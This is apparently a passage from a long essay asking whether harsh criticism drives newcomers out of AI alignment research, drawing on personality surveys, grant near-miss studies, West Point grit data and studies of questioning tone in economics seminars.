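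A comparison group more like alignment researchers would be fairer than the 3,565 Brazilians. Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023) recruited them through social media and university emails in late 2020 for *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*, which tested short forms of a personality questionnaire in Portuguese. More than 70 per cent were women, and the average age was 33. About a third had an unfinished degree and nearly another third had done postgraduate study, so they were better educated than most Brazilians, but probably less educated than alignment researchers.

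Some of these differences should have narrowed the gap in neuroticism. Women usually score higher than men on this trait, and the volunteers answered during the first year of the pandemic, so one would expect a mostly male group of researchers to score lower than the volunteers. But people in different countries may answer the same questions differently. The published norms also run from 0 to 5, although people answered on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes it easy to compare new scores with them incorrectly.

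### The same trait in effective altruists

Data on effective altruists suggest that the result depends heavily on the comparison group. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and it overlaps with alignment research. The company's second survey covered about 250 effective altruists, and they too were more neurotic than the Brazilians.

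The movement's own 2018 survey found the opposite for men. About 1,500 people answered two questions on each Big Five trait, and the analysts compared them with people of the same sex and age group. Men aged 31 to 40 scored 0.37 SD lower on neuroticism than the public (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50). Men in their twenties showed a similar gap.

| Trait | Alignment researchers, 2024, against Brazilian volunteers | Effective altruists, 2024, against Brazilian volunteers | Effective altruists, 2018, against norms by age and sex |
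|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Higher | Higher | Lower among men |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | Higher | Higher among younger men and older women |
| Openness | Higher | Higher | No clear difference reported |
| Extraversion | Higher | Higher | No clear difference reported |
| Agreeableness | No significant difference | Higher | No clear difference reported |

The 2024 survey included only people who spent at least five hours a week on the movement's causes, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In the 2018 data, people who volunteered for more than five hours a week were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than the rest. Differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 comparison is better because it adjusts for age and sex. If someone made the same adjustments for alignment researchers, they might also turn out to be calmer than the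 public.

Lower neuroticism would be consistent with the complaint that harsh criticism selects for thick skin, but it wouldn't show that criticism had driven anxious people away. They may never have joined, because the movement favours risky bets and pays many people through short grants. One of the 2018 survey's analysts said that telling these explanations apart would require measuring people's personalities over several years and recording who dropped out.

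### How an anxious field could still have a filter

Even if alignment researchers are more neurotic than comparable people, as the 2024 result indicates, harsh criticism could have driven out many anxious newcomers if the people who entered the field were more anxious than those who stayed. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety, which is plausible for a field concerned with catastrophe.

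Suppose, in the earlier model, that newcomers average 0.6 SD above the public in neuroticism, half of them leave, and neuroticism correlates −0.3 with staying. The stayers would then average 0.24 SD below the newcomers but still 0.36 SD above the public. A survey of the stayers alone would show that they are more anxious than the public, but not that the more anxious newcomers were more likely to leave. The research itself might also make people more anxious, although personality traits are fairly stable in adults.

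Neuroticism is also a poor measure of thick skin. A researcher may worry a lot about AI but not care what a stranger thinks of his proposal, and a calm person may decide that an unpleasant forum isn't worth the time. Kurt Brown's tolerance at MIRI depended on what he expected and who was angry, and a general question about mood would not measure that. A better survey would ask people how they reacted to particular criticisms, starting when they enter the field. Fellowships could easily survey their applicants and ask again a year later, whether or not they were still working on alignment.

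### Are the people who stayed bold and quarrelsome?

The complaint is also that those who stay are more confident, more contrarian or better connected. The survey results on this are mixed. Fewer than 15 per cent of respondents had a strong taste for risk, but some leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament. Optimists may be more willing to start organisations or better at keeping them going, or success may have made these leaders more optimistic.

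The high extraversion scores surprised one commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who found the community's events friendly to introverts and its communication heavy on text. He was strongly introverted, but said he probably couldn't have worked in AI safety without actively socialising and contacting people. If others had the same experience, the need to make contacts selects for sociable people no matter how polite critics are. This would fit with hiring managers telling MATS that they rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

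Agreeableness is probably the trait most relevant to how people treat each other. Judging by the test statistics in the company's longer report, alignment researchers were about 0.34 SD less agreeable and about 0.31 SD less conscientious than effective altruists. But the agreeableness questions covered only positive qualities, while the 2018 survey of effective altruists also asked about negative ones, such as being critical or quarrelsome. In that survey, many people called themselves sympathetic and warm, and many also called themselves critical and quarrelsome. So alignment researchers could be quarrelsome even if their 2024 agreeableness scores were normal.

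One of the company's researchers wondered whether effective altruists had read "critical" as a compliment to their thinking. If so, their answers should have correlated with openness to new ideas, but the correlation with each of the two openness questions was practically zero.

### Hostility and scientific achievement

A defender of harsh criticism might reply that good scientists have always been difficult people, and there is some evidence for this. *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) pooled studies comparing scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. Creative people were generally more open to experience, self-confident, ambitious, dominant, hostile and impulsive than others, and less conscientious. The differences in hostility and self-acceptance were among the largest.

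This weakens the assumption that a filter favouring confident people is unrelated to ability. The link between confidence and ability may even be stronger among newcomers than among working scientists, because of survivorship bias.

However, the general description covers artists as well as scientists. Hostile people are ready to attack others, but they don't necessarily cope well with being criticized themselves. Self-acceptance is probably closer to thick skin. Confident scientists also have an advantage when researchers judge creativity by reputation, because they are better at getting noticed.

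The evidence is also old. In *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer*, Roberts, Feist and colleagues again describe creative scientists as open, dominant, ambitious, intelligent and low in agreeableness, but note that most of the scientists studied were from the twentieth century. A hostile man in a 1960 department might have done well because he was creative, or because departments then rewarded men who fought for credit. Alignment research now depends heavily on mentors and joint projects, where hostility is probably a greater disadvantage.

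The differences may not be large either. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, a set of notes citing Feist's review, reports that creative scientists score 0.39 SD higher in extraversion and 0.31 SD higher in openness. These figures are second-hand, and the same page lists an impossible correlation above 1, so I use them only as an illustration. A difference of 0.39 SD between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. If thick skin were linked to ability that strongly, and staying depended on thick skin as in the earlier example, losing half the newcomers would raise average ability by only 0.09 SD.

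### How researchers see their own field

The survey also asked respondents which single quality makes a person most effective and which one they thought the community would choose. They greatly overestimated how many of their peers would choose intelligence and underestimated how many would choose a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate or people skills.

Berg and colleagues say that alignment researchers overestimated the value placed on intelligence about 2.5-fold. The company's longer report gives that figure for effective altruists and says alignment researchers overestimated by less, so their true figure is probably lower.

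This mistake could make criticism hurt more. A newcomer who thinks the field prizes intelligence above everything may take a refuted scheme as proof that they aren't clever enough. The refutation would be easier to bear if they knew that many researchers care more about persistence and collaboration. The survey didn't test this, but mentors could easily tell newcomers how their colleagues answered.

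In written answers, respondents described the community as "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders". They worried that it lacked a good way to correct itself or measure the impact of research, and that vague standards could reward people who communicate well over those who make progress. It is unclear how many respondents raised these concerns. Because the company had strong opinions of its own, it had a language model summarise the answers, then chose what it called opinionated takeaways from the summary.

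These complaints fit the selection for shared assumptions in the dispute over CIRL better than they fit selection for thick skin.

Respondents also generally thought current research covered the plausible approaches to alignment poorly and was not on course to solve the problem in time. That agrees with the claim that the field is too narrow. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect people prefer the popular areas because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. Their company pursues neglected approaches itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

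Harsh criticism of theoretical schemes could have contributed to the narrowness, but quick feedback also attracts researchers on its own. Thomas Kwa gave quicker feedback as a reason for moving from theory to interpretability and control. The survey had no question about why respondents had chosen or abandoned an approach, so its results can't separate these causes.

### Nine men to every woman

The company reported that 84 per cent of the alignment sample were men and that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Both figures can be right if some respondents were neither men nor women or didn't give their gender. If all the others had been women, the ratio would have been only about five to one. Of the 124 respondents, 84 per cent is 104 men, and a ratio of nine to one then implies about 12 women and 8 others, so the best estimate is that 9 or 10 per cent of the sample were women. Similarly,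 60 per cent of the effective altruists were men and men outnumbered women by two to one, so about a tenth were neither or didn't answer.

Part of the gender imbalance comes from the subjects alignment researchers study first. MATS compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. MATS suggested that this might reflect their backgrounds, since men are about 80 per cent of people in software engineering and physics and about 60 per cent in mathematics, while women are about 60 per cent in the humanities.

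A field that recruited only software engineers, without favouring either sex, would have four men for every woman, and one that recruited only mathematicians would have three men for every two women. Recruiting from these professions therefore can't explain all of alignment's gender gap, but the cause of the rest needn't be peculiar to alignment. Of 97 AI researchers interviewed about risks from AI, 87 were men and 8 were women, a ratio of almost eleven to one. If that ratio is typical of people who publish in machine learning, alignment is no more male than machine learning is.

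Harsh criticism probably doesn't explain the whole difference between a four-to-one and a nine-to-one ratio of men to women. To do so, it would have to make men 2.25 times as likely as women to stay. In the earlier model, a group that was half an SD more tolerant of criticism was only 1.6 times as likely to stay, even when five in six of its members left. That would raise a four-to-one ratio to 6.4 to one. The ratio could be higher still if critics treated women more harshly or if the sample was recruited on a forum with mostly male readers.

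The ratio of men to women seems to have been nearer five to one among respondents with less than six months' experience. Women might be leaving sooner than men, or the field might have begun to recruit more of them. The difference could also be chance, because only about 30 respondents had less than a year's experience, and one or two more women would change the ratio that much. The field has grown a great deal since early 2024, so its make-up may have changed.

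If the field has lost women for any reason, it may also have lost some approaches to alignment. Female respondents were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a technical background. They were also more in favor of bringing in other disciplines. But these comparisons are based on the answers of about a dozen women.

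## Grant applicants and army cadets: who persists after a hard start

Funding agencies and military academies keep records of everyone who applied or enrolled, including people who later left, whom a survey of working researchers would miss. Social scientists have used these records to see which young researchers carried on after a rejected grant application, which army cadets made it through a grueling first summer, and how well those who stayed later did.

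### Scientists who just missed a grant

The R01 is the main grant for individual projects from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. It was worth about $1.3 million over five years in the period studied here. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH funds most of those that score better than a cut-off. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose proposals scored close to the cut-off between 1990 and 2005. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years; 561 narrowly won funding and 623 narrowly missed it.

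The winners probably already had better records than the losers, so comparing everyone in both groups would reveal little about the effect of rejection. Close to the cut-off, a slightly kinder reviewer could have changed the result, and applicants can't aim for a score just good enough to win. Wang and colleagues compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off on 11 characteristics, including sex, experience, earlier papers and citations, and the standing of their institutions. They found no significant differences before the decision, so any later difference probably came from the decision itself.

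The NIH sometimes doesn't follow the scores, and its officials might make exceptions for especially promising people. Wang and colleagues therefore also used regression discontinuity, a method that relies on which side of the cut-off a proposal fell rather than on whether its author got the money.

Near misses were more likely than narrow winners to leave the NIH system. A year after the decision, the share still active, meaning that they applied for or received NIH grants at some later point, was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses. The gap was 11.8 points in the seventh year. In the regression discontinuity estimate, a near miss led to a 12.6 per cent chance of leaving the system permanently, which would be about 78 of the 623. Some of them may have found other funders or gone into industry.

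Scientists who won grants did not always stay either. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43 per cent had failed to win another.

The remaining near misses did surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Over the next five years, 16.1 per cent of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3 per cent of the narrow winners'. The gap was similar over the following five years. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person, although the near misses had received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years.

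The near misses' advantage was small compared with the variation between papers. In the first five years, near misses averaged 32.3 citations per paper and narrow winners 27.0, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The regression discontinuity estimate was larger, at 34 per cent more citations, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

### Can weeding-out explain the advantage?

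The near misses' advantage could come from selection, from a treatment effect on the people who stayed, or from both. Wang and colleagues tested whether selection alone could explain it.

They first compared the pre-decision records of the near misses and narrow winners who stayed, and found no significant difference. If rejection had mainly removed people with weak records, the remaining near misses should have had stronger records than the winners.

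They then removed narrow winners from the data until the same fraction of each group remained. To favour the winners as much as possible, they dropped those who went on to publish the most papers with the fewest hits. This necessarily raised the winners' hit rate, but the near misses' odds of a paper being a hit were still 17 per cent higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that weeding-out may have played a part but couldn't explain the whole advantage.

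If so, rejection improved the people who persisted, perhaps because they learned from it or worked harder. Wang and colleagues checked whether near misses had taken up more novel work, found better collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution, but none of these explained the gap, alone or together. The winners didn't seem to have become complacent either. A group with clearly better scores had been well ahead of the near misses before the decision, but the near misses performed about as well as this group afterwards.

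Even on Wang and colleagues' interpretation, the field as a whole gains little, though a defender of harsh criticism could use this result to argue that such criticism strengthens the people who stay. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 68 of every 100 near misses stay, and each publishes ten papers. At the hit rates above, the winners produce about 106 hits and the near misses about 109. The improvement in the people who stay roughly makes up for the loss of the others, whose careers in the field end.

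### A replication that points to selection

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research is funded, has since repeated the comparison with almost 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. As before, rejected applicants near the cut-off who later reapplied had a higher citation impact than successful applicants who did so. But according to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, this is probably selection bias. People whose first application failed are more likely to try again if their research has gone well in the meantime.

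The removal test can fail to rule out this kind of selection. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and research goes well for 50 people in each group over the next few years. A fifth of the papers by people whose research goes well are hits, compared with a tenth of everyone else's. Assume also that rejection doesn't affect anyone's work. Sixty winners apply again regardless of how their work is going, but only 40 near misses do, all of whom have work that is going well.

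| Group | People counted | Research went well | Papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners who apply again | 60 | 30 | 15% |
| The same winners after removing 20 of the weakest | 40 | 30 | 17.5% |
| Near misses who apply again | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone in either group | 100 | 50 | 15% |

Removing weak winners still leaves the near misses ahead, because only 30 successful winners applied again and the removal can't raise that number. Comparing earlier records wouldn't reveal the problem either, since nobody knew at the time of the decision whose research would go well.

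Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they got the same result when they counted as active everyone who was still publishing, whether or not they had applied to the NIH again. That definition would miss fewer people, but it still leaves out those who stopped publishing.

The safest comparison includes everyone near the cut-off, as in the last row of the table. RoRI's researchers found no significant difference in citation impact after the first decision when they compared applicants this way. The results of their broader statistical model, which also covered applicants far from the cut-off, changed with the model's assumptions. So the evidence that rejection makes scientists better is now fairly weak, and a poor basis for defending harsh criticism of newcomers to alignment.

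### Dutch scientists who stopped applying

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) had already found that young scientists in the Netherlands did not benefit from losing a grant competition. The Matthew effect is the idea that early success brings later success, whatever a person's ability. The grant was worth €250,000 and was for people who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked applicants and kept strictly to a cut-off, so Bol and colleagues could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers.

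Of these narrow winners, 26 per cent later won the funder's mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers from the main Dutch and European competitions, not counting the first grant. The difference averaged about €180,000. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the first competition, 28 per cent of the winners and 19 per cent of the losers were full professors.

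One reason was that the losers applied less often. 40 per cent of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25 per cent of the losers and 44 per cent of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant, which would have closed 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups. If they had matched the winners' success rate but not their application rate, about 18 per cent would have won, leaving a gap of 8 points due to the difference in applications. Applying less often therefore explains somewhere between a third and a half of the gap.

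RoRI's researchers found a smaller gap in later funding near the cut-off, 20 per cent against 18. They attributed early winners' advantage mainly to applying more often, not to kinder reviews.

The Dutch applicants who lost had stopped entering this competition, but most had not left academia or moved abroad. A headcount of the field would not have shown the change, just as a headcount of alignment researchers would not show that someone has kept a job in the field but stopped proposing their own ideas.

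Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that people with good proposals don't conclude that another attempt is hopeless. Critics of alignment proposals could easily do something similar. A critic who has found a fatal counterexample can still say the scheme was better than most first attempts, if it was. ARC gave entrants roughly this message through its honourable mentions.

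### Were the people who left less able?

Neither study shows that they were. Both show that the narrow losers, as a group, were about as able as the narrow winners when the funder decided. But the weaker members of the losing group could still have been more likely to leave, which would make r_A, the model's correlation between ability and staying, positive.

In the NIH study, the two groups had matching records before the decision, and so did the people in each group who stayed. The simplest explanation is that those who left because of the rejection had about as good a record as those who stayed. This would support the complaint about harsh criticism, at least if a past record is a fair measure of ability.

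But the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. If 80 per cent of winners and 68 per cent of near misses stayed, as assumed above, then 12 of every 80 winners who stayed would have left if rejected. If their earlier records were half an SD weaker than those of the other 68, they would lower the average of the winners who stayed by only 0.075 SD. With about 450 winners and 420 near misses remaining, a difference would have to reach about 0.13 SD to be statistically significant.

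RoRI's explanation instead implies that the people who gave up were, on average, those whose research was going less well. They were not necessarily less able, since research can go badly because of bad luck or because the grant that would have paid for it went to someone else.

The Dutch data can't settle the matter either. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. This suggests that winning or losing has little effect on scientists' measurable output. But they compared winners and losers as groups, without separating the losers who applied again from those who stopped.

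### West Point's first summer

The grant studies measure ability only by a person's record. West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tests its cadets before they start six weeks of exhausting training known as Beast Barracks. They then spend four years in classes and physical training.

Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, analysed a decade of records on 11,258 cadets, with measures of cognitive ability, physical ability and grit, which is perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The 12-item grit questionnaire covers whether setbacks discourage a person, so it is a closer match for thick skin than the general question about anxiety in the alignment survey, though none of its items are about contempt.

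Different traits predicted success at different stages. Grittier cadets were less likely to drop out of Beast Barracks. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of both academic and military grades. Penn Almanac's *Predicting success*, an account from Duckworth's university, reports that grit and physical ability mattered more than cognitive ability for graduating in four years. The Daily Pennsylvanian, the university's student newspaper, reported in 2019 that cadets with the very highest cognitive and physical ability were less likely to graduate. One possible reason is that they had attractive alternatives.

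So the trait that got cadets through the first summer differed from the one that best predicted their grades. In the model's terms, r_T was apparently higher than r_A for this trial. Cadets with more cognitive ability also tended to have less grit, so a trial that selected for grit would, if anything, have slightly favoured cadets with less cognitive ability.

This is the closest measured parallel to the complaint about harsh criticism, but the effect is smaller than the published figure suggests. In a 2009 paper, Duckworth and a co-author wrote that cadets one standard deviation above average in grit were 99 per cent more likely to finish the summer. Taken literally, that is impossible if more than about half of average cadets finish, because the grittier cadets' chance of finishing would exceed 100 per cent. Duckworth later conceded that she had described the result badly (Spokane Public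 Radio, *Angela Duckworth responds to a new critique of grit*, 2016). The figure makes sense as an increase in the odds. If 95 per cent of average cadets finish, their odds are 19 to 1. Roughly doubling those odds gives 38 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

A trial that nearly everyone completes can't change a group much, however harsh it is. If 5 per cent leave and grit correlates 0.6 with staying, those who stay are only 0.07 SD grittier than the original group. In the earlier example, where half left, the gain was 0.48 SD. *The grit effect* reports that about half the candidates voluntarily withdraw from a 24-day selection course for US Army special operations forces, even though all of them have already qualified in a 30-day preparation course. Likewise, the effect of criticism on who stays on a forum depends on how many newcomers it drives away, which can't be judged from a few savage threads.

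### Why cleverer cadets had less grit

West Point's admissions process may partly explain the negative link between cognitive ability and grit. Duckworth and colleagues note that about 14,000 people start the process each year for a class of around 1,200. If the academy selects on a mix of intellect, fitness and character, that alone could produce the link, just as selection produced a negative link between ability and tolerance in the earlier model.

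Research on wider groups fits this explanation. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* cites a pooled analysis by Credé and colleagues that found a correlation of only 0.05 between grit and cognitive ability. Stanek and Ones reported similar figures for persistence and stress tolerance. So among newcomers generally, selecting for grit would do almost nothing to select for intellect, but it wouldn't favour the less clever either.

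Admissions may also explain why cognitive ability predicted graduation less well than grit did. The academy has already rejected most people who couldn't cope with the classes, so differences in cognitive ability among cadets affect fewer outcomes. In wider populations, the evidence doesn't show that grit generally predicts success better than cognitive ability, though several studies found that adding grit improves predictions based on cognitive ability. Psychologists also disagree about how much grit differs from conscientiousness. *The keys to success*, a 2026 study of special forces selection, still describes grit's added value over standard personality measures as controversial.

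The order of the tests matters too. West Point examines applicants' intellect before it tests their endurance, so even badly designed summer training could only remove people from a group already selected for ability. A newcomer who posts an alignment proposal on a forum may face the harshest test before anyone has assessed their ability. If they leave, nobody knows whether the field has lost an able researcher.

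### How far the comparison carries

A narrow rejection is in some ways encouraging, because the applicant learns that expert reviewers thought the proposal was nearly good enough. A newcomer who gets a contemptuous reply is told that the idea was worthless, and perhaps that they are too. Wang and colleagues say they can't yet tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses. Rejected applicants also go without the grant money, so some scientists may have left because they couldn't pay for a laboratory, and a kinder letter wouldn't have kept them. Bol and colleagues likewise name both discouragement and lack of resources as reasons for not applying again.

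Beast Barracks is harsh in a different way. Cadets know about it before they enrol, everyone in the class goes through it, and it ends on a fixed date. Kurt Brown's experience at MIRI suggests that these differences matter, since he had coped with worse treatment in a job where he expected it. A cadet who can march all night while an instructor shouts at the whole company may still give up on research after one respected person calls his idea stupid.

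All these people had also already passed a severe selection. The NIH applicants had years of training and published research, the Dutch applicants had doctorates, and the cadets had won places at West Point. They had put in a lot of work and had good reasons to continue. Someone who has spent two weekends on an alignment proposal loses little by leaving, so harsh criticism might drive out a larger share of newcomers than a near miss did at the NIH. It might also harm each of them less, because they can go back to what they were doing before.

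The grant studies also don't isolate the effect of tone. Some rejected scientists presumably received hostile reviews and others courteous ones, but the researchers compared applicants by score, not by the tone of their reviews.

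## Economics seminars and peer review: who receives the harshest criticism

Economists present unfinished work to colleagues who interrupt them throughout, and their seminars have a reputation for being aggressive. For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (2022), Dupas, Modestino and colleagues had observers record who asked each question, what kind of question it was and its tone. Such records can show whether people who do equally good work get equally harsh criticism, but not whether the same criticism harms some people more than others.

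### What the observers recorded

Between January and May 2019, 77 observers, mostly graduate students, sat in on 460 talks by 113 women and 223 men at 32 universities. The talks included 176 job talks, which departments use to decide whom to hire. Dupas and colleagues considered recording the talks, but many states require consent from everyone on the recording, and the first department heads they approached saw only risks for their departments. The observers therefore logged each question on a laptop or tablet in real time. Some observers feared retaliation, and 46 of the 103 people who collected or processed the data chose to stay anonymous.

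Observers could label a question as a clarification, comment, suggestion, criticism or follow-up, and separately label its tone as supportive, patronising, disruptive, demeaning or hostile. A patronising question might seem kind but showed a sense of superiority over the speaker, and a hostile one was needlessly aggressive. Observers had to judge how the question sounded in a scientific setting, regardless of what the questioner meant or how the speaker took it. Their guide included the line "hostility is not required to make a scientific point". Labelling tone separately distinguishes severe content from a harsh manner, which is hard to do with recollections of MIRI or LessWrong.

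The seminars were milder than their reputation. Ordinary seminars had about 26 questions and job talks about 35, or roughly one every three minutes. Observers labelled only about 7 per cent of the questions as criticism, and they heard at least one hostile question in 4 per cent of ordinary seminars and 12 per cent of job talks.

Women got 3.8 more questions per talk than men, a difference of about 12 per cent. Part of the gap arose because women spoke more often in seminar series where audiences ask many questions. Between women and men who spoke in the same series, such as one university's labour economics seminar, the gap is 2.6 questions. It falls to 2.4, about 8 per cent of the average number of questions per talk, after adjusting for the speaker's home institution, the paper's field and the observer, since some observers log more questions than others.

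None of this shows that the women's work was equally good. As a rough check, Dupas and colleagues adjusted for whether a job candidate's paper was later on track for a leading journal and whether the candidate got a job at a top department. For established speakers, they adjusted for citations. The gap grew slightly among job candidates and didn't shrink much among established speakers. Women's talks also drew larger audiences, but this explained less than half a question of the gap.

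The extra questions were mostly requests for clarification and suggestions. This table gives the adjusted differences, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Label | Average per talk | Extra for women | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 10.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Suggestion | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Criticism | 2.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| Patronising | 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 |
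| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Any negative tone | about 1 | 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.80 |

Women did not get more criticism than men, but they probably got more questions in a bad tone. The difference, if real, is in tone rather than in the severity of the objections, and it is small in absolute terms, at roughly two extra questions for every five talks. The estimate for job talks is slightly higher, at about one extra question for every two talks, so a woman who gave eight talks in a hiring season would face about four more such questions than a man who did the same.

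An average can also obscure the incidents people remember. One observer described a job talk in which a professor disliked one of the speaker's answers and kept talking over her when she tried to move on, until a whole corner of the room joined in.

### How the finding changed between versions

In its first draft, *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Modestino and colleagues, 2021) reported that women were asked 3.3 more questions than men within the same seminar series, and attributed the gap to men in the audience. A year later, the adjusted gap had fallen to about 2.5 questions, though the sample was only two talks smaller, so the change probably came from the analysis or from cleaning the data.

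In ordinary seminars, almost all the extra questions now came from women, who made up about a third of the audience, while in job talks about three quarters came from men. Men also asked nearly three quarters of the extra questions with a negative tone. Dupas and colleagues cite a survey of academics in several fields that may help explain this. In it, men were twice as likely as women to say they had asked a question because they thought they had spotted an error.

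*Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026), the published version, covers thousands of seminars, job talks and conference presentations, and adds software analysis of sound recordings. Audiences still interrupted women more than men in the same series after adjustments for the speaker, the paper and the audience. They also cut women off mid-sentence more often and interrupted them more often in a negative tone. But women in the audience engaged more with female speakers, which Dupas and colleagues interpret as a possible role-model effect.

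According to a summary by economists at the European University Institute (EUI), women in the published study got 10 per cent more questions than men and 44 per cent more questions with a negative tone. The second figure is close to what the 2022 data imply. The average talk drew about one negative question, so even a difference of 0.4 of a question is an increase of about 40 per cent.

Three of the later co-authors also studied recorded talks in two separate papers. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Seré, 2023) again found that audiences interrupted women earlier and more often, and that the extra interruptions came largely from other women. *Gender and Tone in Recorded Economics Presentations* (Handlan and Sheng, 2023) used a neural network, trained on public audio to recognise tones such as happy, angry and fearful, to analyse a 2022 conference. An observer's hopes for the result don't affect how the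 software classifies tone, but it may miss some of what matters here, because a patronising question can sound cheerful.

It was reasonable to worry that the observers' hopes had influenced what they recorded in the original study, since about 73 per cent of them were women and many had signed up at a conference on diversity. But when two observers attended the same talk, their counts of questions were closely correlated (0.92), and male and female observers found similar gaps. Deciding which questions are patronising takes more judgement than counting them, so the agreement on counts doesn't show that those decisions were equally reliable.

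### Is it bad to get more questions?

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn initially expected that economists treated female speakers worse, but became less sure after reading the 2021 draft. In *Madam Speaker*, Simonsohn (2021) pointed out that most of the gap came from talks with very few questions, which were two to three times as common for men. He would prefer the women's distribution of questions, since a talk that prompts hardly any has probably failed to interest anyone.

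He also thought the evidence on hostility was weak. The differences were small, and the two mentioned in the abstract came from a longer list of measures, most of which showed nothing significant. In the 2022 version, two of the five tone labels show differences that are significant at the lenient 10 per cent level after all the adjustments. If audiences treated men and women alike and the labels were independent, two or more would reach that level by luck about 8 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because one question can have several labels, so they aren't independent. The published study is much larger, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the difference is still not large.

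A co-author of the seminar study replied to Simonsohn that the team took no position on the best number of questions. They would have written the same paper if women had received fewer, because the point was that audiences were not blind to the speaker's gender. This is a fair defence, but it limits what a critic of harshness can conclude from the study. Extra clarifying questions from interested women are unlikely to drive anyone out of economics. Negative questions might, but they are far less common.

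Forum authors face the same ambiguity. A newcomer whose alignment proposal gets no replies might have welcomed a few sceptical questions.

Women have also been questioned more than men outside economics. Dupas and colleagues cite a study of videotaped job talks in five engineering departments, where women got more questions and more follow-ups, and another of an astronomy conference, where they got slightly more questions.

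### Silence and seminar rules

None of these comparisons shows that anyone left research. Dupas et al. mention friends and colleagues who reconsidered a career in economics after bad seminars, but give no count. They also looked up where the 80 job candidates were working nearly two years later, as a rough measure of quality. Researchers could use similar records to test whether candidates who had the roughest talks were more likely to leave research. Eighty people are too few for that, but the thousands of talks in the published study might be enough.

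There is better evidence that economists keep quiet. In a 2019 survey by the American Economic Association, 46 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men said they had stayed silent at a conference or seminar to avoid harassment, discrimination or disrespect. Similarly, 47 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men had kept a question, idea or view to themselves at work.

On a bell curve, 46 and 18 per cent are about 0.8 SD apart, more than the half SD assumed in the worked model. But this gap doesn't measure thick skin, because women may have kept quiet more often after being treated worse, because the same treatment bothered them more, or both. The respondents who worked in economics had all stayed in the profession, so a headcount would have missed their silence, as it would miss the Dutch scientists who stopped applying for grants.

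Rules about when people may speak could help, but there is little evidence for them. In summer 2019, observers coded 443 talks at a month-long series of conferences run by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The bureau's president had told participants about the study beforehand. Speakers got 14 questions on average, and women got 1.3 more than men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In macroeconomics the gap was 4.4, and observers rated none of the extra questions as valuable, constructive or collegial.

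Scheduling a formal discussant or saving questions for the end did not close the gap, partly because audiences broke the rules more often when a woman was speaking. Banning questions in the opening minutes seemed to close it, but only 45 talks had such a ban, and the groups that adopted one may have been more considerate to start with.

### Hostile referees and unequal harm

In peer review, other researchers, usually anonymous, judge a paper before a journal publishes it. Most referees write privately to the editor and the author, so they have no audience to impress and the author is not humiliated in public. Some referees are still unpleasant. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* describes comments that demean authors or dwell on their sex, race or country instead of the work's technical merit.

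The seminar study looked at who gets harsh treatment, while Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, also looked at how it affected people afterwards. They ran an anonymous international survey of 1,106 authors in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked participants whether they had received unprofessional comments, and how they thought these had affected their confidence in their scientific ability, their productivity and their careers.

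Respondents in four categories of gender and race or ethnicity had received such comments equally often, but the harm fell disproportionately on groups that are under-represented in these subjects. If that is right, peer review would be unfair even if referees were equally rude to everyone, because it would still select against some groups, much as a single cutoff in the worked model removed more people from the less tolerant group.

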